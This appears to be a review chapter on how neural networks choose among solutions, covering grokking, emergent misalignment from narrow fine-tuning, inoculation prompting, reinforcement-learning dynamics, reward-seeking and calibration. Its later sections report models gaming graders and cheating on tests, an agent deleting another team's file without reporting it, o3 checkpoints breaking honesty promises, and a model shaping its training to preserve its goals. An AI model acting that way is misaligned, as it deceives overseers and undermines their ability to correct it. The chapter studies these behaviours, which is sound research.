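This is a Fourier circuit, a mechanism built from waves. The network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 20, the correct answer is 7, so a + b − c is 100 + 20 − 7 = 113. Every wave then completes a whole number of turns, and every cosine is 1. With equal weights on the frequencies, the logit for 7 is 5 and the logit for 8 is about −1.97. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, because some wrong answer would always have a cosine of 0.998. Adding several frequencies works because the wrong answers with cosines near 1 differ from one frequency to another.

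Interventions confirm that the network uses this circuit. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the hidden units that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the loss halved. Removing those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

The researchers also tracked the two solutions during training. To measure the circuit's progress, they kept only its five frequencies in the logits and computed the loss. To measure memorisation, they removed those frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the Fourier circuit formed and the network increasingly relied on it, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in the next few thousand passes, when weight decay removed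 the rest of the memorised solution. In this set-up, networks trained without any regulariser did not grok.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found a similar change in an image generator trained on modular addition, with pictures as inputs and outputs. The generator also grokked, and it combined periodic features using the same kind of identities.

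### Why weight decay favours the circuit

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that weight decay favours whichever mechanism produces large logits from small weights. Suppose a logit of 1 requires weights of length 1 in the Fourier circuit and length 2 in memorisation, and the total logit must be 10. If the logit grows in proportion to the weights, the weight decay penalty, measured as squared length, is smallest when the circuit supplies 8 and memorisation supplies 2. The penalty is then 8² + 4 × 2² = 80, compared with 100 for the circuit alone and 400 for memorisation alone. In a two-layer mechanism, the logit grows with the square of the weights, so the penalty is proportional to the logit and is smallest when the circuit supplies all of it.

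Memorisation still comes first because the network learns it faster. Varma and colleagues checked this account in a simulation that learned only how strongly to use each of two fixed lookup tables, one of which generalised. The simulation grokked when the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn. Making that table less efficient stopped generalisation, and making the two tables equally fast to learn removed the delay before generalisation.

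The account also predicts that memorisation is more efficient below some critical dataset size, because each new training pair adds to what a memorising network must store, while a network that adds correctly needs no change. When Varma and colleagues continued training an already grokked network on a smaller dataset, it went back to memorising. Near the critical size, they found networks that generalised late and only partly; one reached 83% test accuracy.

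Later work on weight norms mostly fits this account. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that all 20 networks trained on modular multiplication grokked, but networks trained on sparse parity, which asks whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, generalised without delay and finished with larger weights than at memorisation. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a proof by Boursier and colleagues of a similar sequence, in which training first finds a fit with large weights and weight decay then slowly replaces it with one that has smaller weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) reports that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms in two-layer networks.

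### When rounding stops the change

Grokking does not require small weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studies training without weight decay. Once a network has memorised its data, most of the gradient points along the existing weights. Updates in that direction scale up every logit by roughly the same factor, which lowers the loss without changing any answer, as in the linear classifier.

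Eventually this defeats the computer's arithmetic. Let m be the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the combined score of the wrong ones, log Σ exp(zⱼ). The correct answer's probability is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

In standard 32-bit floating point, 1 + exp(−m) rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed loss becomes zero, and so does the gradient p − 1 on the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse. It can happen on small datasets before the network has made any progress on unseen pairs. When the researchers deliberately set the correct logit's gradient to zero, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

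They then made two changes that each allowed networks to generalise without weight decay. One, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. Networks trained this way grokked even though their weights grew substantially. The other change removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. With θ for the weights and g for the gradient, the update uses

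g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ.

These networks generalised without first passing through a long phase of memorisation.

StableMax changes the loss as well as the arithmetic, so it does not prove that rounding was the obstacle. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, provide a cleaner test by keeping cross-entropy and changing only how the computer evaluates it. They compute the gradient on the correct logit as

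−exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)),

which equals p − 1 in exact arithmetic but does not round to zero. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, with no weight decay, the standard code reached 61% test accuracy and then dropped to 23% when m reached the rounding limit. The corrected code continued to 85%.

The drop comes from how Adam scales its steps. While rounding removes the gradients, Adam's running average of their size shrinks. When an example falls back below the limit, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by a very small number and takes a huge step. Even with weight decay, the standard code averaged 94.3% on addition modulo 31, compared with 100% for the corrected code and 97.3% for StableMax. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme logits are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the problem matters mainly for small networks trained long after they have memorised their data.

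Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing runaway logits. This explains why some networks never grok without it and shows that grokking does not require falling weight norms. It explains less well why a network that has already grokked returns to memorising when its dataset shrinks, which Varma and colleagues predicted from the relative efficiency of the two solutions. Weight decay may well both prevent runaway logits and favour the more efficient solution.

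The delay also depends on how the inputs are encoded. The usual encoding gives each number its own input unit. Prieto and colleagues used random 14-bit codes instead, which made the data harder to memorise, and accuracy on training and unseen pairs rose together.

### Simple features take up more room

In networks trained by gradient descent, easy features also account for far more of a hidden layer's variance than hard features that the network outputs just as accurately. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) looked for the causes in a four-layer network trained to output one easy feature and one hard one. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard feature was whether four other bits contained an odd number of 1s. The variance due to the easy feature kept growing after the network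 had learned it, particularly while the network was learning the hard one.

The gap reflects both the order in which features are learned and the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can use various intermediate steps to work out whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s, so the relevant activity may not match the final yes-or-no answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted all the variance related to any pattern of the four bits. With this broader count, the gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first but remained large when it learned both features together.

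Frequency also matters. Features present in 10% of the examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network output both with perfect accuracy. Deeper networks usually showed larger gaps between easy and hard features, but some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reduced or reversed the gap.

Some structure has even less to do with the task. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares autoencoders (networks that encode an input and then reconstruct it) that differ only in their activation function. Standard tanh squeezes each coordinate separately, while the alternative squeezes the whole vector's length and keeps its direction. Representations tended to form separate clusters with standard tanh and to stay continuous with the alternative. Clusters inside a network can therefore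 come from the activation function even when the data have no such groups.

### Narrow fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour

A language model can also fit a narrow fine-tuning dataset in more than one way. If every example shows an assistant writing insecure code, the model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave normally, or it could become harmful in general. Because the dataset contains only code, both solutions can have the same loss, so the loss alone may not determine which one training selects.

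Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that models often take the broad solution, a result they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

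Emergent misalignment depends on the context of the training outputs as well as the outputs themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the dataset framed as educational. Flawed code is evidence of bad intent when the user expects working code, but not when a teacher has asked for examples of flaws.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Several features that became more active corresponded to personas, or kinds of character. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to quotations from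 morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers less common. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

The persona features may explain why the broad solution is easy to learn. The model already has a direction for a harmful character from pretraining, so fine-tuning can fit the data by shifting the model along it. Limiting the shift to one subject requires an extra condition. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) tests this idea by comparing the two solutions in models trained on bad medical advice. Adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects produced the narrow solution, so the architecture does not rule it out. But the broad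 solution reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change, and random changes to the weights harmed it less.

These properties are close to those that favoured one solution over another in the small networks, where weight decay favours mechanisms that need little weight and weight noise favours solutions that tolerate it. In modular addition, the solution with the smaller weight norm was the one developers wanted, but here it generalises harmful behaviour. The comparison does not show that weight norm causes the choice in every fine-tuned model, because the shared persona direction may make the general solution quicker to find as well as smaller in norm.

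### Inoculation prompting

If the prompt affects what a model learns from an output, developers can change what it learns by changing only the prompt. Two groups described this method, called inoculation prompting, in 2025. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and they remove the instruction after training.

Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on data that combined two traits. In one experiment, every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Models trained with an instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but mostly answered in English once the instruction was removed. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and other narrow datasets.

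Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. The cross-entropy gradient shows how this could work. If the model gives a token of insecure code a probability of 0.1, the gradient on that token's logit is −0.9. If an instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient is only −0.1. The model then learns less about the trait, while features the instruction does not make more predictable, such as the capital letters, still produce a large gradient. What the model does learn about the trait may also become tied to the instruction, and so have less effect when the instruction is absent.

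Wichers and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to other flawed training data, including programs that pass the given tests but fail on other inputs, a behaviour related to reward-seeking. Models trained with an instruction to write such programs produced more correct solutions when later given ordinary requests. Instructions that drew out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning generally worked better, so developers can compare candidate instructions before training.

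The method requires developers to know which trait they want to exclude and to describe it well enough for the model to produce it, so it doesn't protect against flaws in the data that they haven't noticed. The model may also still show the trait when a later prompt resembles the training instruction. Both groups worked mainly with supervised fine-tuning, where developers can inspect the outputs before writing the instruction.

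## What reinforcement learning strengthens

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own outputs and a grader's score for each one, rather than from outputs chosen by developers, as in supervised fine-tuning. The score can measure anything a grader can compute, such as whether the final answer is correct or how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the score depends only on the final answer, the objective does not directly score the reasoning that led to it.

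### The policy gradient

Researchers call the model a policy, π, because it gives a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The objective is the average reward,

J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y),

where R(y) is the grader's score. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y|x)].

Here E is an average over answers that the model itself samples. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, but a few samples give an estimate. Subtracting the same baseline b from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1, and a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. The difference A = R − b is the advantage. Each sampled answer then changes the weights θ by

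θ ← θ + η A ∇log π(y|x).

When the advantage A is positive, the policy-gradient update is a cross-entropy step that treats the model's own answer as the target text, with the step size multiplied by A. A negative advantage reverses the step.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The table shows how the advantages depend on the number of correct answers.

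| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt, however close some of them came. A solution the model produces once in 100 attempts appears in 7.7% of groups of eight, and one it produces once in 10,000 attempts appears in 0.08%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, observed this limit in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on physics problems, some of which it almost never solved. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it. None of five ways of supplying the physical set-up of the hard problems during training demonstrably improved results on new problems beyond ordinary RL.

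The advantage applies to the whole answer. If a correct answer contains a useful check, a needless detour and a guess about what the grader rewards, the update makes all three more probable. Training can distinguish between them only by comparison with other answers. Suppose a stock phrase appears in one of the two correct answers in the batch above and three of the six wrong ones. The advantages of those four answers add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero before rounding. If instead re-checking of arithmetic appears in both correct answers and three wrong ones, the total is 1.73. Over many batches, training strengthens habits that tend to occur with reward, whether or not they cause it.

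The same may hold for the internal features behind an answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a mainly theoretical essay, uses "motivations" for high-level features that lie between a model's input and its choice of tokens. If training strengthens these features along with the output, equally rewarding two identical answers could strengthen different motivations. The reward can evaluate only the motivations that the model happens to explore.

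### Long reasoning that nobody specified

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported the best-known example of emergent structure from outcome rewards. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a precursor of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. The rewards did not depend on the length or content of the reasoning. During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. A simple explanation is that answers with such checks were more often correct on hard problems, so the policy gradient made checking more common.

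RL may, however, have amplified habits that the pretrained model already had, as some of the research that Yang reviews concludes. The original GRPO formula also averages each answer's update over its tokens, so it penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token one. This weaker penalty may explain some of the growth in length.

The effect of outcome rewards on reasoning length also depends on the limit that developers set on answer length during training. An answer left unfinished at the limit scores zero. Yang found that RL under a tight limit taught models to fit their reasoning within it, while RL under a generous limit taught them to write more. In the physics experiment, training halved the number of backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" per answer. Accuracy did not change on problems that the model finished both before and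 after training. Much of the backtracking had therefore contributed nothing to accuracy.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards create new abilities or make existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared RL models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with hundreds and could solve nearly every problem the RL models could. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts, at most 1% of the problems were solved only by the RL models.

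RL can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt while lowering its pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

Other findings suggest that RL mostly changes how models use what they already know. According to Yang's review, training on a single example can produce most of the gain from a full dataset, and even spurious rewards can produce much of it. However, one group reports that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve.

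Yang's own study examines accuracy with a single attempt, the figure developers usually report. It compares 20 released RL models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning models they started from. Each model answered physics and mathematics problems eight times under several token limits. A model's accuracy under a limit equals the share of answers it finishes multiplied by its reliability, meaning its accuracy on finished answers. For example, a model that finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right has an accuracy of 40%. If RL raises these figures to 80% and 85%, accuracy rises to 68%. Of that 28-point gain, 25.5 points (0.30 × 0.85) come from finishing more answers and 2.5 points (0.50 × 0.05) from higher reliability.

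A separate term, reach, measures new problems solved. It is the RL model's score on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts finished with a wrong answer, minus the base model's score on problems where all eight of the RL model's attempts did. The subtraction allows for luck, since a model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Giving the base models more tokens closed much of this gap. On the problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the base models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, compared with 68% for the RL models. Where the base models already finished nearly all their answers, the gain came mostly from greater reliability. In all 16 such cases, the RL model was right more often on physics, even on problems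 that both models finished.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. The RL models solved 144 physics problems that the base models did not, but only 3.5% of these cases were confirmed on closer checking. In a random sample of apparently new reasoning steps, nine out of ten also appeared in the base models' answers.

These results cover models that had already learned to reason at length, mostly from the outputs of stronger models, and whose RL training was mainly on competition mathematics. They do not show what much larger RL runs would do. The distinction between reliability and ability also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 60% of the time. With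 eight attempts, the base model would almost always fail and so appear unable to solve the problem, but with 1,024 attempts it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. RL could therefore make long tasks possible in practice without teaching the model any new steps.

In *CO-GRAFT*, Selvendran (2026) identifies more precisely which skills produce the gains in agents that answer questions by searching for information. An RL-trained agent and its earlier version worked on each question together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries and extracting the final answer. Selvendran tested all 16 ways of dividing the roles and computed each role's average contribution to the improvement. RL improved accuracy by up to 32 points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Answer extraction accounted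 for more of the gain in larger models and in those that already formatted their answers well. Smaller base models gained more from reasoning and search decisions that improved together.

### How alternative strategies disappear

Rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others, because they share weights. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, start from a formula for this effect. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of log π for answer i. An update on answer j, with advantage Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of answer i by about

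η Aⱼ (Uᵢ·Uⱼ).

Rewarding one answer makes the other more probable if their gradients point in similar directions, and has almost no effect on it if the gradients are at right angles. Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of answers that respond alike to such updates. On a set of mathematics problems, answers that used the same solution method strongly reinforced one another, while answers that used different methods had weak or negative effects on one another.

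Reinforcement learning strengthens common strategies faster than rare ones, even when both are equally good. Suppose a model uses method A 60% of the time and method B 20% of the time, both always work, and the remaining 20% of its answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.2. But the model samples A three times as often, so if each option has its own logit, the policy gradient is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the ratio of A to B rises from 3 to 3.25.

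Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and under assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two related methods concentrate almost all probability on one strategy per problem. They also derive a minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy. On their account, training reduces the number of strategies until too few remain to sustain the model's accuracy. In their experiments, models from two families improved for a while and then suddenly lost accuracy under each of five training recipes, including two that penalized moving away from a reference model. A fixed penalty cannot guarantee protection, because a large enough difference in reward between strategies outweighs it.

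Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try several solution methods on each training problem and adds a regulariser that stops any one method from dominating. It improved accuracy over standard RL methods by up to 13.4 percentage points in one model family and 11.5 in the other. The same loss of variety could explain why base models overtake RL models when both get hundreds of attempts, since a model that nearly always uses one method will fail on problems that need another. But Huang and colleagues' theorems concern a more extreme outcome, and RL models can lose some variety without a sudden drop in accuracy.

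### Learning what the grader wants

RL can also strengthen a goal that developers did not intend. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead. During training, running right led to the coin, so both goals earned the same reward.

A language model can similarly learn to pursue what its grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on its prediction of what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developers' intentions give the same answers, so the reward does not favour either.

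Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, works as follows:

1. Write two matched sets of synthetic documents about the preferences of a grader and another authority, such as users or the company's leadership. In one set, the grader prefers behaviour X and the other authority prefers Y. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
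2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without stating the preferences in the prompt, and compare how often each does X.

If behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the difference in behaviour between the copies measures reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning because many of the claims were implausible, and a model given them in a prompt might treat them as false or as signs of a test. One claim in the documents, for example, was that OpenAI's leadership required a particular way of writing loops in code.

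They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that trained its capabilities. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
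|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's reasoning often made the choice explicit. The 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion did not make it much more dishonest. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

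Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences about coding style, such as double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the checkpoints' choices changed comparatively little. RL therefore seems to have increased sensitivity to graders specifically, rather than to documents about preferences in general.

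Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The size of the effect may depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that fine-tuned gpt-oss models carry cheating over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. It also reports that RL produced less cheating than the researchers had expected.

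The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the released model. Models can also recognise the evaluations. In selected transcripts, some sided with users because they thought the grader would reward that, and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test. Such a model would appear less reward-seeking than it is. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal.

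The trend did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, when vigji (2026) applied the method to it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* One possible reason is how varied the training tasks were. A habit that suits one task earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can help in many tasks. A toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that with enough variety in training, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

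Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking would be hard to remove by training. Punishing bad behaviour might only teach the model what the grader rewards in that setting. Adding more kinds of task doesn't help if the model correctly predicts what the grader will reward in each. Inoculation prompting can reduce the problem but can still produce unwanted generalisation. Training on overt cheating has also increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts, as narrow fine-tuning did.

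### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Comparing checkpoints can show that a trait became more common, but not which part of training was responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition to identify the cause by quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested the framework on several RL pipelines. They want its measurements to give researchers a shared way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread, and to help developers address the root cause of misaligned traits.

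A model's own reasoning about training could become one of those pressures. Suppose a model reasons that its actions during training will shape future models, and chooses those actions to protect goals it believes its developers want. The same reasoning could also preserve bad goals. This might happen through the policy gradient, because an action the model avoids during training can't be rewarded, and any reasoning that accompanies a well-rewarded answer becomes more probable along with the answer.

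### Cheating rates in current models

News reports in December 2026 said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals, based on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

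The benchmark compares 20 models on one set of tests. It does not track cheating over time or measure its causes, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen shows that a recent release date does not guarantee a low rate. Results also depend on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never cheated. But when AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all of them sometimes took forbidden shortcuts, at rates of 7.8% to 14.1% according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

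A low rate of cheating is also compatible with reward-seeking, because a model that believes the grader punishes cheating has a reason not to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, varying what the agents knew about which work would be accepted. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Beliefs about the grader cannot explain all of this cheating, however, since most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

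## Scoring rules, calibration and guessing

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models even though calibration is not an explicit goal, while reinforcement learning often leaves models overconfident. Most graders in reinforcement learning check whether an answer is right and ignore the model's confidence, but a different formula can make confidence part of the score.

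### Formulas that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule grades a stated probability q against what actually happens. The rule is proper if stating the true probability p gives the best expected score. Cross-entropy, also called log loss, is proper. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected loss and its derivative are

E[L] = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

dE[L]/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

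The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = p.

The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is also lowest at q = p. The absolute difference between q and the outcome is not proper. Lower scores are better, and the table shows the expected value of each score when the true probability is 0.7.

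| Stated probability | Log loss | Brier score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a model is penalized by the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), it does best by reporting full confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Improper rewards are still in use. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent ones, including one based on the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

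### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

The proof concerns a perfect optimum, which real models do not reach. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is close to calibrated under a weaker condition, when no simple adjustment to its predictions would lower its loss much.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a group of questions but gets only 60% right. Lowering its confidence to 60% on the whole group would reduce the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain, but they assume that pretraining finds them.

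This adjustment is difficult for a language model because it can phrase the same answer in many ways. To become less confident in "Paris", the model must also lower the probability of "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", starting from the first token. So before it starts writing, it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues predict calibration only where a model can easily make that estimate.

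They tested this in more than 650 experiments on four model families. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. When pretrained models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one. This fits the hypothesis, since a model usually cannot predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning.

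Many fine-tuned models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the pretrained version and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early example from 2023, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

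### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

A penalty of L for wrong answers changes the expected score for answering to p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

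| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score if 30% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | above 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Right-or-wrong rewards also distort the probabilities with which a model chooses its answers. Suppose that, on questions a model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that chooses them at those rates gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always chooses A gets 0.7. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. *SanSi* (2026) describes such a reward as training the answer rather than the probability.

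*SanSi* fixes this by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its chosen answer. If the model chooses A with probability a, the average reward is 0.7 − a for A and a − 0.7 for B. Both are zero at a = 0.7, so on average training stops changing the probability there. On average, the policy gradient lowers the Brier score. In three training runs of a model that picks from fixed options, this reward gave accuracy within a percentage point of supervised training and slightly better calibration. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that developers who know the correct label can train directly on a proper scoring rule, which avoids the noise of sampling answers.

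### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable and that the usual way of scoring models then helps them persist.

The first part extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. About 20% of birthday statements in fresh text would therefore be about people whose birthday is not in the training data. A model that imitates the text produces such statements about as often, and it can only guess the date.

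More precisely, if s is the share of one-off facts among N training examples, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

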